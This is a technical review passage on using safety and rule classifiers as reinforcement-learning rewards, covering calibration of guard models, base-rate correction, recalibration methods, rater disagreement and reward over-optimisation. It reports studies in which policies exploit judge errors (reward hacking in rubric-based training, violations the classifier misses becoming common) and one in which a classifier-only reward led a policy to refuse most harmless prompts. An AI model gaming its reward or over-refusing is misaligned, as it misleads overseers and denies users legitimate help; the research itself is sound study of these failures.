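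| Conversion | Strict (*b* = −2) | Accurate (*b* = 0) | Lenient (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | −0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| log *q* | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| Log-odds | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Verdict | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 |

Three of the four conversions switch from penalizing reply C to encouraging it somewhere in the table. Log-odds do not, which is an advantage to weigh against the bland replies and unlimited rewards they can produce. Clipping removes some of this advantage, because a shift pushes some replies past the clipping limit and not others.

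The protection also weakens when a developer adds up several rules. The total is then the sum of *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ plus a constant, so each rule's stretch acts as an unintended weight. Suppose the medical classifier has a stretch of 0.5 and the threat classifier a stretch of 2. One reply has true log-odds of 1 on the medical rule and 3 on threats, for a total of 4, and another has 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Ignoring the constant, the measured totals are 6.5 and 5.5, so the worse reply gets the smaller penalty, although each classifier ranks the two correctly under its own rule. Fitting the rules' weights to ranked replies can compensate for the stretches. If the developer adds up *q* or log *q* instead of log-odds, the shifts also change how much each rule counts.

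Shifts that depend on the prompt are common in practice. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts and replies, by replacing the reply with a single space and asking for a judgement of the reply. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. If we treat these averages as single probabilities, the prompt alone shifts the log-odds by about −2.2, a slightly larger shift than in the strict column of the table.

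In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's average probability that the reply was unsafe rose by 0.39, and the share of replies it flagged rose by 42 percentage points. Results for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and replies, barely changed.

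A polite refusal of a dangerous request is safe text after an unsafe prompt. If the prompt influences the guard classifier, its pass/fail verdicts may fail the refusal along with every other reply in the group. All the replies then get the same reward, and the group provides no training signal. Log-odds would still separate the refusal from a harmful answer, provided the prompt shifts both by the same amount.

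### Soft, hard and clamped labels

The best-known evidence that the size of a probability matters comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that used a language model's judgements in place of human labels for harmlessness. The researchers gave the model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, and asked it to choose (A) or (B). They rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1, then used them as training targets for a preference model, together with human comparisons for helpfulness. The preference model's score served as the reward, so the probabilities affected the reward only indirectly.

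When the judge answered directly, soft labels such as 0.7 worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and a calibration plot on 438 test comparisons supports this. When the judge reasoned step by step first, the reasoning usually stated which option was better, and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. The main results use the narrower range. Without the limits, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

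The 40–60% result supports caution about overconfident labels, but it doesn't show that labels should be calibrated. Nearly all the probabilities after reasoning were close to 0 or 1, so the 40–60% limits turned nearly every label into 0.4 or 0.6. For example, if the judge picked the better reply 75% of the time, a calibrated label for its pick would be about 0.75, and 0.6 would be too low.

The limits may have worked by shrinking the reward. A preference model trained on a target *t* fits it exactly when the two replies' scores differ by log(*t*/(1 − *t*)):

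| Target | Score difference |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |

Limiting the labels to 40–60% therefore caps the target gap for any one comparison at 0.41. Every run used the same reinforcement learning settings, so smaller gaps could have acted like a heavier KL penalty. They would also have reduced the influence of the harmlessness comparisons relative to the human helpfulness ones. Bai and colleagues report the improvements as impressions, without scores, so we can't separate these explanations. The comparison of soft and hard labels is similarly ambiguous, because soft labels also carry finer distinctions between pairs.

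### Saturated probabilities in reasoning models

Judges that reason before answering are now common, and they have the same problem Bai and colleagues met. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested how well the probability of an answer token predicts whether the answer is right. In four models that answered without reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80. In reasoning models, correctness explained a median of only 0.6% of the variation in that probability. Kumaran attributes this to the uncertainty being spread across the whole chain of reasoning, with little of it left at the final token.

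Asking the model to state its confidence in words is an imperfect replacement. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16. These models were answering questions, not checking rules, but the finding may also apply to judges because a verdict is a kind of answer.

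Training may add to the overconfidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that base models are well calibrated, while GRPO and similar algorithms lead models to give confident wrong answers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes overconfidence in tasks with random outcomes to GRPO. A judge built from a model trained this way may also be overconfident. Bai and colleagues' direct-answer judge was a pretrained model without this training.

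In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimated a judge's uncertainty from its internal activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple regression on the activations at the last token, to predict whether the verdict was correct, using the Brier score as the training loss. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge that reasons before choosing between two replies.

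| Source of the probability | Correctness pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Majority vote of ten samples | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe did far better on the first two sets and used about a tenth of the computation that voting did. It did worse on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate. Radharapu and colleagues explain that constant high confidence looks well calibrated when a judge is nearly always right.

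Voting can still help if the developer considers how the votes split as well as which answer won. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* fits a calibration method to the full distribution of votes, because a narrow win is weaker evidence than a consensus.

### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

In 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. When the models judged replies, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from a Qwen model and 37.3% on replies from Koala, an older chatbot.

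More recent classifiers rank better but aren't clearly better calibrated. The next table gives some of Lek and colleagues' results from September 2026. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking, as AUROC does, but focuses on how well the classifier finds unsafe cases.

| Guard model | AUPRC (higher is better) | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
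| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Of the six models, Qwen3Guard ranks replies best but has the worst expected calibration error (ECE). Llama Guard 3 ranks them much less well but has the second-best ECE. Developers who need only a ranking would therefore pick a different model than developers who need meaningful probabilities.

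NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log-loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it makes more mistakes with extreme confidence. These mistakes matter a great deal when the reward is log *q*, because a compliant reply adds −log *q* to the log-loss, and this is exactly the penalty it would wrongly receive in training. Log-loss on compliant replies is therefore a more useful test than ECE for this reward.

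Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the reply and measures how well it can fill them in, as a log-likelihood, first when told that the reply is safe and then when told that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is its log-odds. The others predict a verdict word instead. When the researchers made the same network do that, its average AUPRC over five benchmarks fell from 91.6% to 88.9%.

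Ranking also seems to hold up better than calibration when the data changes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was right and tested them on datasets they hadn't seen. AUROC stayed high, but the best ECE was 0.206.

### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when violations are rarer in use than in its training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on adversarial dialogues, where 25% break the rule, and uses it on ordinary dialogues, where 1% do. The classifier gives a reply a violation probability of 0.8.

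1. The odds of a violation are 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. Before reading the reply, the odds in the training data were 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.
3. The reply therefore multiplied the odds by 4 ÷ (1/3) = 12. This is the likelihood ratio: such a score is 12 times as common among violations as among compliant replies.
4. In ordinary use, the starting odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101.
5. The corrected odds are 12 × 0.0101 = 0.121, and the probability is 0.121/1.121, or about 0.11.

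Counting replies gives the same answer. Suppose 60% of violations and 5% of compliant replies get this score. Among 2,000 training dialogues, 300 of the 500 violations and 75 of the 1,500 compliant replies get it, so the share of replies with this score that are violations is 300/375, or 0.8. Among 10,000 ordinary dialogues, 60 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 compliant replies get it, so the share is 60/555, or about 0.11.

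The correction only shifts the log-odds by a constant 3.5 towards compliance, so it doesn't change the differences in log-odds reward between replies to the same prompt. It matters most for a constraint on average violations, and it also changes *q*, log *q* and the position of a threshold.

LLaDA-Guard calculates the probability that text is unsafe as if safe and unsafe text were equally common. If only 1% of replies were unsafe, a reported probability of 0.99 should be 0.50.

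The correction assumes that violations look the same in both settings, as do compliant replies, and that only their proportions change. This may not hold for rules. If the text of a reply determines whether it breaks the rule, changing the mix of replies doesn't change whether any one of them is a violation. Reply D names a drug and a dose, and it breaks the medical rule however rare such replies are, but the correction would still cut its violation probability from 0.95 to 0.37. The correction makes sense only to the extent that the classifier's score loses information about the reply, so that compliant and violating replies share the same score.

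The base rate also varies by prompt. Medical violations may occur in 1% of all replies but 30% of those to people who describe symptoms, and for the latter the classifier trained on data with 25% violations needs almost no correction. *Available Guardrails* (2026) found that reweighting can correct for a change in class proportions, but not for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. That kind of change requires new labels.

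### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

A developer with labelled replies can fit a correction to the scores without retraining the classifier. Let *s* be the classifier's log-odds of a violation.

Platt scaling fits a slope *c* and an intercept *d* by minimising log-loss on the labels:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(c\,s + d)$$

This exactly reverses the stretch and shift described above. Temperature scaling fits only the slope, usually written as 1/*T*, and sets *d* to zero. A temperature above 1 reduces overconfidence by pulling all the probabilities towards 0.5. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a lenient classifier or a changed base rate.

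Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function. It sorts the replies by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring one has a lower observed violation rate, giving both the average rate of the merged group. This can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't. But replies on the same step get the same probability, and these ties can erase part of the ranking that training relies on.

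The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many violations they contain. If a share *v* of *n* labelled replies break the rule, the standard error of the intercept is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,v\,(1-v)}}$$

To bring the standard error in the log-odds down to 0.25, which corresponds to an error of about 28% in the odds, a developer needs at least 85 labels when 25% of replies break the rule and about 1,600 when 1% do. Both samples contain roughly 20 violations. Temperature scaling needs fewer labels because it has one parameter, and isotonic regression needs more because it estimates a rate for every step. A common rule of thumb is to have about 1,000 labels before choosing isotonic regression over Platt scaling.

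Fitting a separate calibration for each of Sparrow's 23 rules would take about 37,000 labels on randomly sampled replies, if 1% of replies violate each rule. Labelling high-scoring replies more often and giving them less weight in the fit would reduce this number. So would sharing one slope across similar rules and fitting a separate intercept for each.

Fitting one calibration curve to all rules takes less work than fitting one per rule, but it can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 to replies under two rules, and these replies break the first rule 10% of the time and the second 50%. If both rules are equally common, the pooled violation rate is 30%, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. No curve fitted to the pooled scores can separate the two rules, because the replies have the same score under both.

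Liu, Huang and colleagues found that a single correction can transfer poorly. They fitted a temperature for each guard model on one set of prompts and applied it to four sets of replies. The average ECE fell for eight of the nine models, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels and estimates a model's bias from its score on a blank input. When the models judged replies, this reduced one model's ECE from 26.1% to 19.0% but raised MD-Judge's to 33.3%.

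Park and colleagues likewise found temperature scaling inadequate for process reward models, which score partial solutions. These models often overestimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, especially for weaker language models and unfamiliar, difficult problems. That chance depends on which language model will finish the solution, but the reward model isn't told which one it is. The researchers retrained the reward model's final layer on measured success rates to predict a range of likely values, so a cautious user could take the lower end.

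### When raters disagree about the rule

Measuring calibration means comparing the predicted probability of a violation with how often violations occur, which requires agreement on whether each reply broke the rule. Raters may not agree on reply C, since half might say that recommending rest and ice is medical advice and half might call it common knowledge.

One definition of the true violation probability is the share of raters who would object. Reply C's 0.5 is then exactly right, and a better classifier would output the same number. Another definition assumes that the rule has a correct reading, perhaps one that the people who wrote it would settle on after discussion. Reply C then either breaks the rule or doesn't, and 0.5 only reflects the classifier's uncertainty. The first definition suits a rule about what offends people. The second seems better for a rule about medical advice, where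 the developer can decide what the rule was meant to prevent and rewrite it.

The labelling method can switch between these definitions without anyone noticing. If each reply gets one randomly chosen rater, the labels average out to the share of raters who object. If three raters vote and the majority decides, a reply to which 20% of raters object gets a violation label only 10.4% of the time, and one to which 40% object gets it 35.2% of the time. In both cases, majority voting multiplies the log-odds by roughly 1.5. A classifier trained on majority votes will therefore look overconfident when tested against individual raters, even though it has learned its labels correctly. Sparrow's developers dropped the "unsure" ratings, which probably also pushed the probabilities away from 50%.

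The choice of raters also matters. Bai and colleagues warn that their absolute harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, may be poorly calibrated because workers grade differently from one another. A reply's probability could also change if doctors replaced crowdworkers, even with the same reply and classifier.

Reasoning judges may fit the first definition badly. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that written reasoning can suppress valid alternative readings and push a model towards the most popular answer. If 60% of raters object to a reply, a judge that gives 0.99 after reasoning has identified the majority view, but its score doesn't reflect the 40% who didn't object.

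### What each use requires

| Use of the classifier, for one rule unless stated | What must be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several replies | The order within a prompt |
| Log-odds reward | The order and relative spacing within a prompt |
| Verdict | Which side of the threshold each reply falls on |
| Reward of *q* or log *q* | The order for the best and worst replies, the actual values for those in between |
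| Sum of log-odds over several rules | The spacing within each rule, and a common scale across rules |
| Product of helpfulness and *q* | The ratios between compliance probabilities |
| Limit on average violations | The average, for each group of prompts that has its own limit |
| Log *q* as conditioning on compliance | The probabilities themselves |

A developer could remove the need for calibration within a prompt by using each reply's rank as its reward. But tiny differences between harmless replies would then count as much as real violations, as with GRPO's division. *Range-GRPO* (2026) is a compromise that bases the update on the order of the replies and uses calibration to decide how far to trust that order. It uses labelled examples to give each reply a range of plausible rewards, compares the ranges in pairs, and gives less weight to comparisons that involve wide ranges.

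It is still unclear whether calibration improves a trained policy beyond what good ranking achieves. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiments, the judge with the trained readout was better calibrated than the ordinary judge and produced a slightly better policy. But it also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often at every level of difficulty, so either better calibration or better ranking could explain the gain.

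Researchers could separate the effects of calibration and ranking by stretching and shifting one classifier's log-odds by known amounts, first equally for all prompts, then differently for each prompt, and then differently for each rule. The order of replies within any prompt and rule would stay the same, so ranking couldn't explain a difference between the resulting policies. They would train policies on each version, using several conversions from classifier output to reward, and compare them at equal KL divergence. If the shifts are equal for all replies to a prompt, unclipped log-odds should produce the same policy. For *q*, log *q* and verdicts, the results would show how much miscalibration a developer can tolerate before paying for thousands of labels.

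## Whether the signal stays reliable as the model changes

A classifier's calibration and ranking accuracy are measured on a particular set of replies, but training changes the replies the policy produces. The policy produces more of whatever the classifier scores favorably, including violations it misses.

Suppose 79% of the starting policy's replies to medical questions comply, 20% are violations that the classifier catches, and 1% are violations that it misses. The classifier gives the caught violations a *q* of 0.05 and all other replies 0.98, so it classifies 99% of the replies correctly. The table applies the formula for the best policy, with log *q* as the reward. In the last two columns, people also prefer the replies that break the rule, so the preference score adds 1 to the reward for those replies.

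| Reply | Starting policy | log *q*, γ = 0.2 | log *q* plus preference, γ = 0.2 | log *q* plus preference, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 79% | 98.75% | 34.7% | 93.5% |
| Violation, caught | 20% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Violation, missed | 1% | 1.25% | 65.3% | 3.2% |

With log *q* as the only reward, training cuts violations from 21% of replies to 1.25%. But the classifier misses almost all of the remaining violations, compared with 5% of violations before training, even though it scores any given reply the same as before. It would still be 99% accurate on a test set drawn from the starting policy. Once the preference score favours violations, missed violations become the usual reply, while the average *q* stays at 0.98. A heavier KL penalty keeps missed violations rare, but the model then still produces some violations that the classifier catches.

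### Over-optimisation in preference models and judges

The standard account of this problem is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

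They described the gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. When the policy picks the best of *n* replies, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls as *n* increases further. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

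Simple random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy indicated. Fixed error rates in the verdicts would likewise shrink the training signal without reversing it. The fall therefore points to a different kind of error, such as one that depends on features of the reply that the policy can change.

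Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of labels. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of *M*. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log *M* from 9.2 to 11.5 and the achievable improvement by about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They reweighted or selected replies from a fixed policy, though, and did not run reinforcement learning.

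Judges that check written criteria show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak or a strong judge and had three frontier models check the results. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three frontier models rejected.

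| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with outside models before training | New credits that all three reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the weak judge's new credits were wrong by this test, even though its agreement rate was 83%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

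Even with the strong medical judge, which was more accurate, outside models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things a reply should contain, and training made replies longer and less accurate. A list of prohibitions mostly covers things a reply should avoid, so training on one may cause less of this problem. In this experiment, however, the share of avoidance and correctness criteria that replies met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

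How soon the scores diverge varies widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time to a judge to compare the reward with and without it. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to exploitation, which started between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the biased feature was already correlated with good answers. The worst case ended at 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without the bias. Four of the six cases began after step 100, so a short run that shows no exploitation is weak evidence that a longer one would show none.

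### A calibrated judge measured during training

These studies compare average scores or verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked whether a judge's probabilities stayed calibrated on replies from the policy it was training. They ran the mathematics experiment in which a judge with a trained readout did as well as the answer key.

The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a problem and an answer. An added output layer turns the model's last internal state into probabilities for named options, here "correct" and "incorrect". Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then applied Platt scaling, fitting its two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models. They froze both parameters before training, so the policy's own answers played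 no part in the calibration.

The experiment's other judge used the same underlying model, prompt, averaging and calibration labels, but took the ordinary token probabilities (the softmax). Each training run produced 25,600 answers, eight for each of 32 problems at each of 100 steps. All the answers were marked against the answer key, but in the judge runs these marks did not affect the reward.

| Measured on the policy's own answers | Trained readout | Softmax |
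|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The gap between reward and accuracy stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the policy was not finding answers that the judge overrated. A steady underestimate does little harm, because the baseline removes any error shared by all the answers to a problem. The two columns describe answers from different policies, so part of the difference may come from the answers.

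Better calibration had little visible effect on the policy. The trained readout's lead over the softmax judge, 76.8% accuracy to 75.5%, is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1 points). In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could provide much training signal there.

Calibration worsened when the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the expected calibration error rose to 0.11. The base rate probably explains much of this, because 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct. A judge calibrated on those answers should overestimate the share of correct answers when only 17% are correct and underestimate it when most are, and this judge did both. Changing the prompts can therefore worsen calibration even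 if the policy has hardly changed.

The experiment is encouraging for rule-following, but the evidence is indirect. The judge assessed mathematical answers, which are either correct or incorrect, while it is often debatable whether a response violates a rule against medical advice. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one small policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, and one random seed. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, which may have made its errors harder to find. The judge is also a product of their company, FuturixAI, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

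### A safety classifier as the whole reward

Training can also go wrong even when the classifier makes no mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open safety classifiers, gives an example. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on harmful prompts with two different rewards. The classifier-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mixed reward, a safe reply that answered the user received a helpfulness score from another model, a refusal received at most −5, and unsafe content received at most −10.

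To avoid testing the policy with the classifier that had trained it, they used a large Qwen model and WildGuard, another safety classifier. These are the results when the policy replied without reasoning first:

| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Classifier only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
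| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The policy trained only on the classifier reward became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, the policy refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. With reasoning switched on, refusals rose from 6.5% to 95.2% under the classifier-only reward and fell to 6.2% under the mixed reward.

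Qwen3Guard correctly labelled these refusals safe, but the reward had no term for helpfulness, and the training prompts gave the policy no incentive to answer anything. At OpenAI, unbalanced comparisons had taught a preference model to overrate refusals, which led to much the same behaviour. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, which guards against this behaviour because an unhelpful refusal receives a low reward.

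The mixed reward's gains came with some loss of safety. The two evaluators give different estimates of that loss, and WildGuard's 98.1% may be too high because WildGuard resembles the classifier used in training. But WildGuard's score was already 17 points higher than the other evaluator's before training, so the gap doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit a weakness shared by WildGuard and the training classifier.

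Training can also keep changing the policy after its replies have become safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts with two competing rewards, one for harmful content in its reasoning and one for safety in its final answer. The reasoning reward still dominated training after the answers became safe. Harmful and harmless prompts shared one KL budget, and the reasoning on harmless prompts also became more harmful, which made the answers less helpful and worsened over-refusal.

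### Missed harm during training

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tracked a safety classifier's misses during training. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the reply was harmful, and on other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the reply was a refusal.

Before training, the classifier Jev had a low expected calibration error of 0.014 on one set of human-labelled replies, and it never confidently flagged a harmless reply. But it passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies with at least 93% confidence. The average error stayed low despite these misses because they were few compared with the total number of replies.

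The researchers then trained two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 300 steps, with Qwen3Guard as the main outside check. When the reward was Jev's probability, the number of confidently missed harmful replies fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven. In most runs it fell more slowly than the number of caught harmful replies, so misses made up a growing share of the harm that remained. This resembles the second column of the table at the start of this section. When the reward was Jev's probability rounded to a verdict, the number of confidently missed harmful replies rose in both runs.

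That comparison is the most direct evidence so far for using a probability instead of a verdict in safety training, but it rests on two verdict runs with a single policy model. Qwen3Guard, the outside check, also raised many false alarms. In a human audit of replies from the end of training, only 13.3% of those that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful. The counts of missed harm include these false alarms, so a change in how often Qwen3Guard raises them could look like a change in harm.

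Training with Jev's probability still made the policy much safer overall. With a helpfulness term added for harmless prompts, training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on a standard benchmark.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct way to keep the classifier reliable is to label replies from the current policy and retrain on them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets part of the benefit from old labels. It retrains the preference model during the run and weights each labelled reply by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that wrote it, so a reply that has become ten times as likely counts ten times as much. This method beat the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks, even with retraining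 only every few updates. Reweighting can't help with kinds of reply missing from the old data, which need new labels.

Labels are most useful on replies that the classifier passes, because those include the violations it missed. If 1% of passed replies break a rule, a developer has to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach for a model that proposes experiments. Between segments of training, the researchers run some of the proposals that the reward model rates highest and add the real outcomes to the reward model's records. The reward stays fixed within each segment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its reward model at every iteration, before using it to score new outputs.

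Recalibration needs fewer labels. In a test on fixed answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated their judge with 100 labelled programming answers, which lowered its ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090. They propose the same fix for hard mathematics problems but have not yet tried it during training. Recalibration would not catch the missed violations in the opening example, because they have the same *q* as the compliant replies.

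Adding a second classifier gives limited help because classifiers tend to miss the same replies. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed. Together they would miss 6% of the harmful replies in that test, compared with about 1.4% if their errors were independent. Lee and colleagues found ten replies from late in training that Jev had confidently passed but people judged harmful, and even frontier models caught at most one of them. Requiring several classifiers to pass a reply also produces more false alarms, which could encourage refusals.

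Another approach is to vary the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, omitting the same part for all replies to a prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged a stronger outside judge's scores over steps 400 to 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. Some newer methods instead give more weight to the criteria that best separate the current replies. Doing this lowered the medical average to 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was exploiting. The rubrics in these tests described good answers. If a rubric listed prohibitions instead, the policy could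 break a rule without penalty on any step that left that rule out.

An outside judge shows when the reward has stopped working, though it doesn't improve the reward itself. In the medical run without dropout, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the outside judge could not explain this pattern, because it would shift the judge's whole curve up or down. The outside judge can't be used in training, or the policy will start to exploit its errors as well.

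Early stopping limits the damage if the developer knows when to stop. The training reward doesn't show when, since it peaked at or near the end of all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how likely it would have been to write the same replies without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the outside models' score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. A developer could put a list of rules in the prompt in the same way, but the measure would not show which rule the policy had begun to break.

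The KL penalty works mainly as another form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, also concludes that the penalty alone isn't enough, because a policy can exploit a reward model's flaws without moving far from its starting point. This is possible in the opening example because the missed violations already made up 1% of the starting policy's replies.

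### Calibration on the policy's own replies, rule by rule

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, but for mathematics. Lee and colleagues followed a safety judge through training, but they used one broad question about harm and checked the judge mostly against other models. Neither experiment shows whether a rule classifier's score of 0.8 on medical advice still means an 80% chance of a violation after 300 training steps, or whether its probabilities for threats drift at the same rate.

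To test whether the signal stays reliable, researchers would freeze a rule classifier, train a policy on rewards from it and save the policy at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, people would judge a sample of the policy's replies under every rule. For each rule, the researchers would report the classifier's log-loss, expected calibration error, miss rate and false-alarm rate against those judgments. Repeating the runs with different ways of converting probabilities into rewards would show whether some push the policy towards the classifier's errors faster than others.

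Because violations are rare, the researchers could oversample replies with uncertain scores and replies where a second classifier disagrees with the first, then reweight the results. They would also need a random sample of replies that the classifier confidently passed, to find violations that both classifiers miss.

The prompts should be the same at every checkpoint. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge became overconfident when the problems got harder, so a change in the mix of prompts could be mistaken for drift in the policy. If the prompts, the classifier and the raters' instructions are fixed, a rise in one rule's calibration error beyond sampling noise would have to come from the policy's new replies.
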